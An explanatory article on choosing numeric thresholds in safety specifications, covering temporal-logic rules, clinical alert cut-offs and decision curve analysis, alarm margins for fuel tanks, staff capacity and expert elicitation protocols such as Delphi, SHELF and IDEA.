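# Setting numeric thresholds in AI safety specifications

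## What a numeric threshold does in a safety rule

A safety specification is a written set of conditions that an AI system, or the system it controls, must satisfy. Many of these conditions contain a number, such as a vehicle's maximum speed, the predicted risk at which hospital software alerts a nurse, or how many seconds a driver may look away from the road before a warning sounds. Such a number is a threshold, the point at which the required action changes. The choice of threshold largely determines how much danger goes unnoticed and how often the alarm is false.

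Engineers have long used numeric thresholds. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe how engineers of critical systems such as aircraft specify constraints on what the system may do and failure rates it may not exceed, then check the finished system against them. By their account, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of that final check. The accidents came from failures at an earlier step, when engineers should have established that the requirements covered the hazards. A wrong threshold is a failure of this earlier kind, since a system can meet it and still do harm.

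### One rule in words and in symbols

Take a rule for a car's automatic transmission: whenever speed exceeds 50, engine speed must be below 3000 within three time units. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Transformation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic Using LLMs*, use a version of it to introduce signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Their version covers the next 27 time units, and they write it as

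$$G_{[0,27]}(\text{speed} > 50 \rightarrow F_{[1,3]}(\text{rpm} < 3000))$$

G means "at every moment in the interval" and F means "at some moment in the interval". To check a recorded drive, a program finds every moment from 0 to 27 when speed is above 50. For each one, it searches the period from one to three time units later for a moment when engine speed is below 3000. If any search fails, the drive has broken the rule.

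The everyday wording holds three numbers. Speed 50 switches the demand on, 3000 is the limit and three time units is the deadline. The wording alone settles none of them: the sentence would read just as well with 60, 3500 and five, and it gives no unit for speed or time. (The 27 probably comes from the length of the simulation, because 27 plus 3 makes 30, the span of most other rules for the same transmission model.)

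The formula also contains a number that the sentence does not, the 1 in the second interval. Suppose speed goes above 50 for an instant, and the engine drops below 3000 half a time unit later but is back above 3000 before a full unit has passed. If it stays above 3000, the car satisfies the sentence but violates the formula. Because F requires only one moment below 3000, an engine that dips below 3000 and immediately rises again can satisfy both, which is not what someone worried about engine wear would want.

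The transmission model is a standard test case for falsification, the automated search for a run of a system that breaks a given rule. *Constraining Counterexamples in Hybrid System Falsification* (2020) lists several of its rules in pairs that differ only in their numbers. Both rules in one pair require speed either to stay below 100 for the first 29 time units or to stay above a floor for the last time unit; the floor is 75 in one rule and 70 in the other. Researchers can vary these numbers freely because no car depends on them. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (2018) uses a bound of 0.008 in its rule on deviations in an engine's air-to-fuel ratio, and explains that a falsification competition had adopted this bound to make violations hard to find but not too hard. That reason makes sense for a competition but wouldn't justify a limit for a real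 engine, and the formula doesn't show why a bound was chosen.

Ye and Yin (2026) observe in *Feedback Makes Perfect* that people who write requirements routinely leave out thresholds and time limits, so whoever turns a requirement into a formula has to supply them. The formula may then present the translator's assumptions as the writer's. They propose translating the formula back into plain language and asking the writer to approve it, which catches numbers the writer did not intend but can't show that an intended number is right.

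### The kinds of number and what each one rests on

The 3000 in the transmission rule is a physical limit, meaning that it applies to something a sensor measures. Nuclear plants set such limits on pressure, temperature, flux and flow, and Bloomfield and Rushby call a set of these limits a protection envelope. A few measurements outside the reactor core are then enough to protect it without detailed sensing inside. Setting a physical limit requires evidence about how harm occurs, such as the pressure at which a vessel starts to fail, and about the sensor's error.

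In practice the basis for a threshold can be much weaker. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) points out that medical guidelines favour figures that are easy to remember. Two widely used severity scores place a threshold for serum creatinine, a marker of kidney function, at 3.5 mg/dL. In intensive-care records, Lengerich and colleagues found that the risk of death peaks at about that value and then falls as creatinine rises further, although worse kidney function should mean higher risk. Their explanation is that patients above the threshold receive more aggressive treatment, which would also have helped some patients below it. This is an inference from observational records, but biology does not easily explain a break in the death rate at a round number.

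A cut-off, by contrast, is a threshold on a model's score, which has no physical meaning that an engineer could look up. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested a widely used model that scores patients from 0 to 100 on their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one of the four health systems in the study needed a cut-off of 14, and the others needed 29, 35 and 37. A patient who scored 30 would have triggered an alert at only two of the four. Each site had fine-tuned the model on its own records beforehand, which may account for part of the spread. Either way, setting a cut-off requires data from the place where people will use it.

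A time threshold needs evidence about how quickly harm follows. According to *Understanding Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, a guide by Seeing Machines, a supplier of driver-monitoring technology, European Union rules require a warning after at most 6 seconds of looking away at 20 km/h or more, and after at most 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more. A car travels about 33 metres in 6 seconds at 20 km/h and about 49 metres in 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h. A European Commission document on driver distraction reports that crash risk rises significantly once a glance away from the road exceeds two seconds. Both legal limits are longer than that. A warning at two seconds would sound far more often, so the limits probably also reflect how many warnings drivers will tolerate, which no study of crash risk could establish.

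Durations are also easier to mistranslate than other numbers. In another example from Fang and colleagues, a robot that comes within 1 metre of an obstacle must then keep at least 1.5 metres away "for at least 30 consecutive seconds within the next 50 seconds". On a natural reading, the whole 30 seconds must fit inside the 50, so the robot has to be at least 1.5 metres away by second 20. Their formula allows the 30 seconds to begin as late as second 50.

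A tolerated failure rate applies to a whole system or a component over time, and setting one starts with deciding how much harm is acceptable. The best-known figure in aviation is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that it comes from a target of less than one accident per 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, for all of an aircraft's systems together. A typical large aircraft is assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and dividing 10⁻⁷ by 100 gives 10⁻⁹ for each. The 100 is a convention, and with 1,000 such conditions the same target would require 10⁻¹⁰. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can confirm the rate by watching one aircraft, and engineers have to argue for it from analysis. The overall target depends on how much risk is tolerable, which Bloomfield and Rushby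 treat as a social and political matter. They mention a judgement that people tolerate deaths caused by autonomous vehicles 100 times less than deaths caused by human drivers.

A threshold can also trigger a review, in which people re-examine the rule itself. A hospital might decide to re-examine its cut-off if the number of alerts in a day passes some figure. To set that figure, the hospital needs an estimate of how much the daily count varies when nothing is wrong.

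### The outcomes of an alert rule

An alert rule can turn out in four ways. It can raise an alert when the danger is present (a true positive) or when it is absent (a false positive), and it can stay silent when the danger is present (a false negative) or when it is absent (a true negative). Four rates summarise a large number of cases:

- The base rate is the share of all cases in which the danger is present.
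- Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that trigger an alert.
- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alert. Medical papers usually report specificity, which is 100% minus this rate.
- The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct.

People often confuse the false alarm rate with the share of alerts that are false. A false alarm rate of 10% means that 10% of harmless cases trigger an alert.

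All of these except the base rate change with the threshold. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) shows this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If doctors act at a predicted risk of 6%, they catch 98% of the cancers with a false alarm rate of 39%. If they use the same model but wait for 50%, they catch 76% with a false alarm rate of 10%. A claim that a model "has 90% sensitivity" therefore means little without the threshold.

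Choosing a good threshold is separate from producing good probabilities. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, among 100 women to whom it gives a 30% risk of cancer, about 30 have cancer. Anyone with the outcomes can check this. The threshold is a choice about when to act, and raising or lowering it doesn't change the probabilities. But a rule such as "alert at 5% risk" depends on calibration. If the model doubles every small risk, the rule alerts at an actual risk of 2.5%.

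A rule can set a threshold on an uncalibrated score, as long as nobody reads the score as a percentage. In *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) tested a score from 0 to 100 that warns of deterioration in hospital patients. At a cut-off of 93, only 9.0% of alerts were followed within 24 hours by a transfer to intensive care or a death. The researchers assessed calibration separately and found that the model's predictions closely matched events at low scores but understated the risk at high ones.

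The action a threshold triggers matters as much as its value. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a study of deaths in neurological intensive care, reports that nearly 70% of the patients above its cut-off survived to discharge. The cut-off might justify a closer look at those patients, but the study warns against using it to limit treatment.

### A ward example: 1,000 patients, 20 in danger

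Suppose an AI system scores 1,000 hospital patients a day, of whom 20 will deteriorate, a base rate of 2%. The hospital is considering two cut-offs on the score, a lower one (A) and a higher one (B).

| | Cut-off A | Cut-off B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 2% |
| True alerts a day | 16 | 10 |
| Missed patients a day | 4 | 10 |
| False alerts a day | 98 | about 20 |
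| Positive predictive value | 14% | about 34% |

For cut-off A, 80% of the 20 patients in danger gives 16 true alerts, and 10% of the 980 others gives 98 false ones. Nurses receive 114 alerts, of which 16 are correct, and 16 divided by 114 is 14%. In general, with sensitivity *s*, false alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*,

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Cut-off A produces six false alerts for every true one, even though its error rates look respectable, because there are 49 harmless cases for each dangerous one. A small share of the harmless group therefore outnumbers a large share of the dangerous group. For even half of the alerts to be correct, sensitivity would have to be 49 times the false alarm rate. At 80% sensitivity, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1.6%, roughly a sixth of A's. Cut-off B gets closer but misses six more patients a day.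 The better choice depends on the harm of a miss and on how many alerts the staff can answer.

The share of a cut-off's alerts that are correct depends on the base rate. If 200 of the 1,000 patients were going to deteriorate, cut-off A would give 160 true alerts and 80 false ones, a positive predictive value of 67%. If only two were going to deteriorate, about 98% of its alerts would be false. At the 6% threshold, ADNEX has nearly four times the false alarm rate of cut-off A, but 64% of its positive results are correct because 41% of the women in the data had cancer.

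Wong and colleagues found that sepsis alerts with cut-offs that caught 60% of cases had positive predictive values between 13% and 26%, with base rates between 1.8% and 6.4%. The hospital with the lowest base rate had a positive predictive value of 20% because its false alarm rate was only 4%. The hospital with the 13% value had more than twice the base rate, but a false alarm rate of 17%. An alert is more likely to be false when the condition is rare, but better separation of sick from healthy patients can partly offset this.

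These percentages also depend on what counts as one case. The ward example counts each patient once a day, but real systems recalculate scores far more often, every 15 minutes in the hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a positive predictive value of 14.5% when it counts each hospital stay once. When it counts every prediction, the value drops to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. Its authors expect this ratio to contribute to alert fatigue. Churpek and colleagues also counted every score, which is one reason why their 9.0%, at a sensitivity of 52%, is so much lower than the 34% of cut-off B. The invented ward example probably also overstates how well its model would perform.

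Daily totals also vary by chance, and a review trigger has to allow for that. Cut-off B produces about 30 alerts on an average day. If patients' scores vary independently, the count will reach 35 by chance on about one day in six, but hardly ever 50. A hospital that reviewed its rule whenever the count reached 35 would therefore review it about once a week, even with nothing wrong.

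## Working out the number from harms, physical limits and staff capacity

A hospital choosing between two alert cut-offs can work out much of the answer before it asks an expert for a number. It can compare the harm of a missed case with the harm of an unneeded alert, and count how many alerts its staff have time to examine. Where the danger is physical, such as a tank overflowing, engineers can calculate a threshold by working back from the point where damage would occur. These methods use different information and can give different answers for the same rule.

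### From harms: the cost-ratio formula

Suppose a model gives a patient a probability *p* of deteriorating. Let C_F be the cost of an unneeded alert and C_M the cost of a miss. An alert is unneeded with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)C_F. Staying silent has an expected cost of *p*C_M. The alert is the better choice when *p*C_M is at least (1 − *p*)C_F, which rearranges to

$$p \ge \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

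The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to an unneeded alert. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. A ratio of 9 gives 10% and a ratio of 4 gives 20%. The formula also gives the ratio that a threshold implies. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) point out in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* that a 5% threshold means treating a miss as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. A hospital that picks 5% because it is a round number has adopted that ratio, even if nobody there discussed it.

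Doctors call this the treatment threshold. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test* traces it to a 1975 article by Pauker and Kassirer in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the harm of treating one who does not. This is the same formula, with B in place of C_M and H in place of C_F.

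The older notation makes it clearer what to include in C_M, the harm of a miss. B is the difference between a sick patient's outcome with treatment and without it, so C_M should include only the harm that a timely alert would have prevented. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the two events are equally bad, the drug is worth giving to patients whose risk is 10% or more, because a tenth of 10% is 1%, which matches the side effect rate. If it lowered the risk by a fifth, it would be worth giving from 5%. A ward that responds slowly to alerts likewise gains less from each one, so its threshold should be higher.

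C_F depends on what people do after an alert. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, with suspected lung cancer, where they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. A false prediction of death can also be harmful in itself. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* mentions premature pessimism about a patient's chances, a harm its net benefit analysis left out.

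The probability in the formula also has to refer to the right event. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome twice, once in the probability and once in the harm. Suppose a disease kills 20% of untreated patients, and a treatment halves that figure but kills 1% of everyone who receives it. Treatment saves 10 in 100 people who have the disease, so it breaks even when the probability of disease is 10%. A patient with that probability has only a 2% risk of dying from the disease if untreated. The correct threshold for a model that predicts these deaths instead of the disease is therefore 2%, and using 10% would set it five times too high.

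### Comparing cut-offs with decision curve analysis

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, turned the formula into a way of comparing models. For a threshold *t* and *n* cases, they calculate

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The last fraction equals C_F/C_M, so at a threshold of 5%, each false alert cancels one nineteenth of a true one. On the ward, cut-off A has a net benefit of 16 − 98/19, or about 10.8 per 1,000 patients, which is equivalent to finding 10.8 patients in danger with no false alerts. Cut-off B has a net benefit of about 9.0.

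The same comparison is easier to follow as total harm per day. If an unneeded alert does one unit of harm and a miss does 19, A does 4 × 19 + 98 = 174 units a day and B does 10 × 19 + 20, or about 210. A therefore does less harm. The two are equal when a miss is about 13 times as harmful as an unneeded alert, and below that ratio B does less harm.

The figure of 13 comes from the patients whom A adds. Moving from B to A produces 84 more alerts, of which six, or about 7%, are correct. A 7% threshold corresponds to a ratio of 13. A's overall positive predictive value of 14% is the wrong figure for this choice because it includes the high-scoring patients whom B would have caught anyway.

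A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the two simplest policies, acting on everyone and acting on no one. The ward's results look like this:

| How many times worse a miss is | Equivalent threshold | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Above 34% | No alerts |
| 2 to 13 | 7% to 34% | Cut-off B |
| 13 to 220 | 0.45% to 7% | Cut-off A |
| More than 220 | Below 0.45% | Examine all 1,000 patients |

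Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, explains the outer boundaries. A set of alerts is better than none if its positive predictive value exceeds the threshold. Cut-off B's value is 34%, so it is better than no alerts at any threshold below that. A set of alerts is better than acting on everyone if the rate of danger among the patients it leaves out is below the threshold. Cut-off A leaves out 886 patients, of whom four (0.45%) are in danger, so it is better than acting on everyone at any threshold above 0.45%.

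The range of reasonable thresholds has to come from the harms first, and the curve then shows whether the model is useful within that range. People often use these curves to choose a threshold where the model does best, which Vickers and colleagues call a fundamental misunderstanding. For prostate biopsy, they stop their own curve at 20%, because they think it unreasonable to require a higher risk of aggressive cancer before accepting a biopsy.

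General measures of accuracy can rank the wrong test higher because they don't account for harms. Assel and colleagues compared two tests for a condition with a base rate of 20%. The first had 95% sensitivity and a 50% false alarm rate, and the second had 50% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate. The second test had the better Brier score, which measures how far predictions fall from outcomes. At a 5% threshold, however, the first test had a net benefit of 0.169, while the second had 0.098, which was worse than treating everyone (0.158). At a 20% threshold, the two tests had the same net benefit.

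### Why the probabilities have to be calibrated

The formula gives the wrong answer if the outcome does not occur in about 5% of the patients whose predicted risk is 5%. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every prediction of a cancer model by 10. The model would still rank patients in the same order, but a man with a 40% risk would appear to have a 4% risk and would probably decline the biopsy he needed.

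Van Calster and Vickers, in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, tested how distorting correct probabilities in simulated data affected net benefit. Every distortion they tried lowered it, and some made the model worse than having no model. Underestimating risk could make the model worse than acting on everyone if the threshold was below the base rate, while overestimating risk could make it worse than acting on no one if the threshold was above the base rate. The ward has a base rate of 2% and a threshold of 5%, so overestimates are the greater concern there.

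Ordinary training choices can produce large overestimates. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, on coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease, describes a model whose developers had increased the share of rare cases in its training data. Before correction, the model predicted about 18 aneurysms for each one that occurred. A simple adjustment made the predicted and actual totals match, but there were so few cases that the predictions could still be off by a factor of two in either direction.

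Moving a model to a new hospital can have a similar effect. Van Calster and Vickers developed a model on Norwegian testicular cancer patients and tested it on patients in Indiana, where the outcome it predicted was about half as common. The model did worse than one of the two blanket policies at thresholds up to 15% and between 65% and 90%. Recalibrating it removed the problem. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues add in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* that recalibration can be worthwhile even for a model that already beats both policies.

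*A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* notes that errors close to the threshold matter most. With a 5% threshold, mistaking a 3% risk for 6% triggers an alert, but mistaking a 60% risk for 80% changes nothing. A hospital that doesn't trust its model's probabilities can instead count the misses and false alerts that each cut-off produced on past patients, then multiply each count by the harm assigned to that type of error. The 174 and 210 units came from that calculation.

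### From a physical limit

Where harm begins at a known physical value, engineers can work backwards from it. Let L be the point of damage, *e* the most by which the sensor may read low, *r* the fastest rate at which the quantity can rise, and *d* the time from crossing the threshold until the response takes effect. The highest safe alarm setting is

$$\text{threshold} = L - e - r\,d$$

An example is a fuel tank that overflows at 15.00 metres. Its gauge may read 5 cm low, and at the fastest filling rate the level rises 2 cm a minute. Staff need 15 minutes to notice the alarm, confirm it and close the valve, during which the level rises 30 cm. The alarm therefore has to sound at 14.65 metres or lower. If a second pipeline doubles the filling rate, the alarm limit drops to 14.35 metres. The tank's usable capacity therefore has to be smaller than the volume it physically holds. After the explosion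 at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, the Health and Safety Executive's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* included the definition of tank capacity among its measures against overfilling.

Many plants also have an automatic shutdown, or trip. If the tank's trip closes the valve in two minutes, the trip can be set as high as 14.91 metres. To give staff a chance to prevent the trip, the alarm has to sound 15 minutes earlier, at 14.61 metres. This assumes that the alarm and the trip use the same gauge, so its error affects them equally.

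Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, used the same arrangement in a simulated chemical plant supervised by a language model. The reactor tripped at a pressure of 3,000 kPa, and its alarms were set inside the trip limits. In one run, the pressure alarm activated the language model after 2.9 hours. With only its basic controls, the plant tripped at about 6 hours, roughly three hours after the alarm. The simulation gave the model three minutes to decide. A human crew would also have had ample time in that run, but an alarm has to allow for the fastest disturbance, which may leave far less.

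Alhazmi's software also calculated the time left before each limit by dividing the remaining margin by the current rate of change. A tank at 14.20 metres and rising 2 cm a minute has 40 minutes left. An alarm based on time left sounds at a lower level when the tank fills faster, whereas a fixed level has to be set for the fastest rate. Noise in the readings can look like a trend, however, so Alhazmi's software treated a reading as stable if its slope was smaller than the slope's statistical error. Plants also filter noise by sounding an alarm only after a reading has stayed high for some time, but that delay uses up response time and should be counted in *d*.

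Wider margins can reduce throughput and cause false alarms. In Alhazmi's simulation, the language model kept the average peak pressure 23 kPa lower than the plant's advanced control system did, but it ran the reactor on about 19% less feed. If an engineer assumes the worst sensor error, the fastest rise and the slowest crew all at once, the alarm will be safe but may also sound during normal operation. The calculation gives the latest useful moment for a warning, but not how many warnings will be false.

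### From staff capacity

The simplest way to derive a threshold is from working hours. If examining a patient takes 10 minutes, the 114 daily alerts from cut-off A need 19 hours of nursing time and the 30 from cut-off B need five. Staff who can examine only 30 alerts a day can keep up only with B. If they used A and examined 30 of its alerts at random, they would reach about four of the patients in danger, compared with ten under B. Examining the 30 alerts with the highest scores would be the same as using B.

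With a capacity limit, the hospital only has to rank patients and go down the list until the time runs out, so it doesn't need calibrated probabilities. The limit does have to leave room for busy days. If alerts average 30 a day, there will be more than 30 on nearly half of all days. To stay within 30 on 19 days out of 20, the average would have to be about 22.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) formally describes two ways to set a threshold for software that monitors AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools. The operator can give each kind of error a weight and minimise the weighted total, as in the cost-ratio formula. Alternatively, the operator can fix a false-alarm budget, the highest false alarm rate that users will accept, and catch as much as possible within it. The budget must apply to the unit of work that people review. If each harmless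 task involves ten independent checks, a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate per check will raise at least one false alarm in 40% of those tasks. The false alarm rate can also exceed the budget on new data. In one of Gao's tests, cut-offs meant to give a 10% rate gave between 18.7% and 20.0%, so a team staffed for 10% would have had nearly twice as many false alarms as it expected.

### What to do when the derivations disagree

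On the ward, A is the better choice judged by harms, but there are only enough staff for B. The hospital could add staff to run A, which would take about 14 more hours of nursing time a day and catch six more patients, or a little over two hours for each extra patient. Managers can compare that with what the same hours would achieve elsewhere.

A better model would also help, but to catch 16 of the 20 patients with only 30 alerts, it could raise at most 14 false ones. Its false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 1.4%.

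Two tiers are often more practical. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for a doctor who can order a test. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats at once above the upper one, and between them orders the test and acts on the result. The ward could send a nurse straight to anyone above cut-off B and arrange a quick second check, such as a repeat set of vital signs, for the 84 patients between A and B. Suppose the check picks out 80% of those in danger and 10% of the others. Nurses would then have about 42 alerts a day and would reach nearly 15 of the 20 patients. That is still more than 30 alerts, so the hospital would have to find some extra time or make the check stricter. If a miss counts as much as 19 unneeded alerts, misses and unneeded alerts would total about 126 units a day, compared with 174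 for cut-off A. The two-tier system is better as long as each check counts for less than about half an unneeded alert. The check must also provide new information, because a second model using the same readings would probably repeat the first one's mistakes.

If none of this is possible, the hospital can use B and accept missing about six more patients a day, or 2,200 a year. It should record that figure, the reason for accepting it and who accepted it. Otherwise a later reader may think B was the cut-off justified by the harms, and keep it even after the hospital has more staff.

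The cost comparison also overstates the case for A, because it assumes that nurses act on every alert. If nurses acted on every true alert under B but on fewer than 88% of true alerts under A, B would be cheaper even at a ratio of 19.

A physical limit leaves less room for compromise. If the tank's alarm has to sound at 14.65 metres but normal filling reaches 14.70, setting the alarm higher means accepting that staff may not be able to stop an overflow. The operator can instead fill the tank to a lower level, fill it more slowly or install a faster valve.

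### Separating facts from value judgements

Each derivation combines things that experts can estimate with a choice that no measurement can settle.

| Derivation | Facts | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | How often the danger occurs; how much harm a timely response prevents | How many unneeded alerts one miss is worth |
| Physical limit | Point of damage; sensor error; speed of the process; response time | How unlikely a combination of bad conditions the margin must cover |
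| Capacity | Minutes per alert; staff on duty | How much time to take from other work |

Djulbegovic and colleagues build this separation into their formula. For a model that predicts the harmful event itself, their threshold is the risk of harm from treatment divided by the proportion of events that treatment prevents, then multiplied by a weight for how bad the treatment's harm is compared with the event. Clinical trials supply the first two figures and the patient supplies the weight, so two patients can accept the same trial results and both be right to choose differently. In the heart drug example, 1% divided by 10% gives a threshold of 10% when the weight is 1. A patient who considers the side effect twice as bad as a heart attack has a weight of 2 and a threshold of 20%.

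Such weights can be hard to state. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* gives the example of a woman with a high inherited risk of breast cancer who is considering having both breasts removed, where the psychological and social costs are hard to quantify. Choosing which costs to count is also a judgement. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) noted that the best cut-off for a test depends on whether the physician cares about health costs, financial costs or the information the test provides.

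A doctor can adjust the threshold for each patient. Vickers and colleagues describe a man with school-age children who wants any lethal cancer found early, and an older patient whose doctor doubts the value of early detection. An automatic alert usually applies one threshold to everyone, so somebody has to choose it on behalf of people who would disagree about it. Someone with the authority to accept the consequences, such as a hospital's medical director, should make that choice. If the data scientist who builds the model picks the number, the hospital has delegated the decision without saying so.

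The person in charge may not need to give an exact ratio. On the ward, A is better than B at every ratio above 13, so a director who thinks a miss is between 15 and 50 times as bad as an unneeded alert already knows that A is better on harms. If the director's range is 5 to 30, it includes 13, which is a reason to use a more careful method of estimating the ratio.

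## Asking experts for the number

When no records supply a figure that a threshold depends on, someone has to estimate it. A medical director who thinks a miss is between 5 and 30 times as bad as an unneeded alert needs a narrower estimate to choose between the ward's two cut-offs. The tank formula needs a response time, which the engineer may never have measured for a night crew. Elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining such estimates and their uncertainty. *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (2025) cites a review of 69 environmental risk models, 18 of which relied on expert judgement and learned none of their figures from data.

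An expert's estimate is weaker evidence than a measurement. People state ranges that are too narrow and drift towards the first number they heard, and most of the procedure for asking experts is meant to limit these two problems.

### From "what is a safe level?" to questions with answers

Nobody could check an answer to "What is a safe cut-off for this ward?", because the question mixes several facts with a choice about values. A good test of a question is whether a stranger with complete records, or the results of an ideal experiment, could settle it without asking what it meant. For the ward, the vague question becomes four:

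- Of the next 1,000 patient-days, how many will end in a transfer to intensive care or a death within 24 hours?
- Of 100 such patients whom a nurse reaches within 30 minutes of an alert, how many will avoid that outcome because the nurse came?
- How many minutes will a nurse spend on an average alert?
- How many unneeded visits is it worth making to reach one more patient in time?

Nurses and doctors can estimate the first three. The last is a value judgement for the medical director.

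Breaking a question into smaller ones can go too far. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) designed a procedure that breaks up questions for expert panels on AI-enabled cyberattacks. They found smaller questions easier to answer, but warn that experts may imagine a different scenario for each one, so that the combined answers describe an impossible scenario. They stop dividing a question when data already exist on the overall outcome.

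### The procedure in order

In the fuel tank example, the alarm level depends on how fast the crew responds. The organisers first define the quantity as the number of minutes between the alarm sounding and the valve closing fully, on a randomly chosen night filling next year. If they asked only for the "response time", some experts would count from when an operator notices the alarm.

They then write down the criterion for choosing experts before inviting anyone. Here they would want operators who have worked nights, an engineer who knows the valve, and perhaps someone from a similar site. About ten experts is typical. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reanalysed 45 published studies, which had 453 experts in total.

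Every expert receives the same evidence, such as drill records, the valve's tested closing time and reports of past incidents. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports from a workshop of 22 specialists that experts struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data to start from. The evidence should not include a proposed alarm level, because the estimates would tend to cluster around it.

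Each expert next gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best value, in private and before any discussion. Asking for the extremes first makes people think about how the response could go wrong before they choose a best value. The facilitator in *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) told the panel that the best value need not lie in the middle. For example, a crew can't respond much faster than the valve closes but can respond far more slowly, so the best value for its response time may be closer to the lowest value than to the highest.

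In the discussion, a facilitator shows the estimates without names and asks for the reasons behind them, especially for the outliers. For example, one operator may know that a single person covers two control rooms after midnight. The experts then revise their estimates in private.

Averaging only the ends of the experts' ranges can give a misleading result. Suppose one expert expects 4 to 8 minutes and another 14 to 22. The averaged range is 9 to 15 minutes, most of which both experts consider unlikely. It is better to treat each expert's answer as a probability distribution and average the distributions. The result keeps both possibilities, with an upper end close to 22 minutes. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025) notes that some clinical trial teams take the median answer instead. Extreme opinions don't move the median, but it is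 unclear how it accounts for the experts' uncertainty.

Finally, the organisers record the question, each expert's answer and reasons, and how they combined the answers. If the combined distribution has a median of 10 minutes and a 95th percentile of 20, the tank formula puts the alarm at 14.75 metres for the median and 14.55 metres for the 95th percentile. The panel can't decide which level to use, because that depends on which slow responses are rare enough for the alarm not to cover.

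### Four protocols

The best-known protocols arrange these steps differently.

| | Delphi | SHELF | IDEA | Cooke's classical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Organisers fix the questions and a stopping rule | Experts learn some basic probability | Experts investigate the question | Organisers find seed questions |
| First estimates | Private | Private | Private: low, high, best and confidence | Private: usually 5%, 50% and 95% values |
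| Contact | Anonymous summaries | Guided discussion | Discussion of anonymous estimates | None required |
| Revision | Repeated rounds | The group works towards one distribution | One private revision | None required |
| Combination | Summary of the last round | Consensus | Average | Average weighted by past accuracy |

Delphi needs no meeting, and anonymity makes it harder for a senior person to dominate. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes a Delphi study in which 20 security practitioners used three rounds to agree on defences against social engineering. It recommends reporting how many people dropped out between rounds and fixing the stopping rule in advance. Several rounds take time, and people may move towards the middle without learning anything new. Agreement is evidence of what the experts think, but they may all be wrong.

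SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, relies on a facilitator who guides a group of experts towards a consensus. *Had enough of experts?* (2024) describes one of its techniques, the roulette method, in which experts place chips in bins to build a distribution. With 20 chips, each stands for a probability of 5%, so an expert who puts one chip in the bin "over 20 minutes" gives that outcome a 5% chance. The experts have to explain their judgements during the discussion, and the organiser gets a single distribution and the reasons for it. However, SHELF requires a skilled facilitator and a time when everyone can attend, and a consensus can hide a disagreement that the person setting the threshold should know about.

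IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. Experts may argue freely, but they don't have to agree. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used the protocol to rank emerging issues and kept scores anonymous in both rounds to reduce peer pressure. For an interval, experts give four answers in order: the lowest plausible value, the highest, their best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies between the first two. The last answer lets them choose a range they find natural and then say how much they trust it. The organisers can rescale the ranges to a common confidence level. If an expert gives 10 to 20 minutes with a best estimate of 14 and is 60% confident, a simple rule multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end by 90/60, which gives a 90% range of 8 to 23 minutes.

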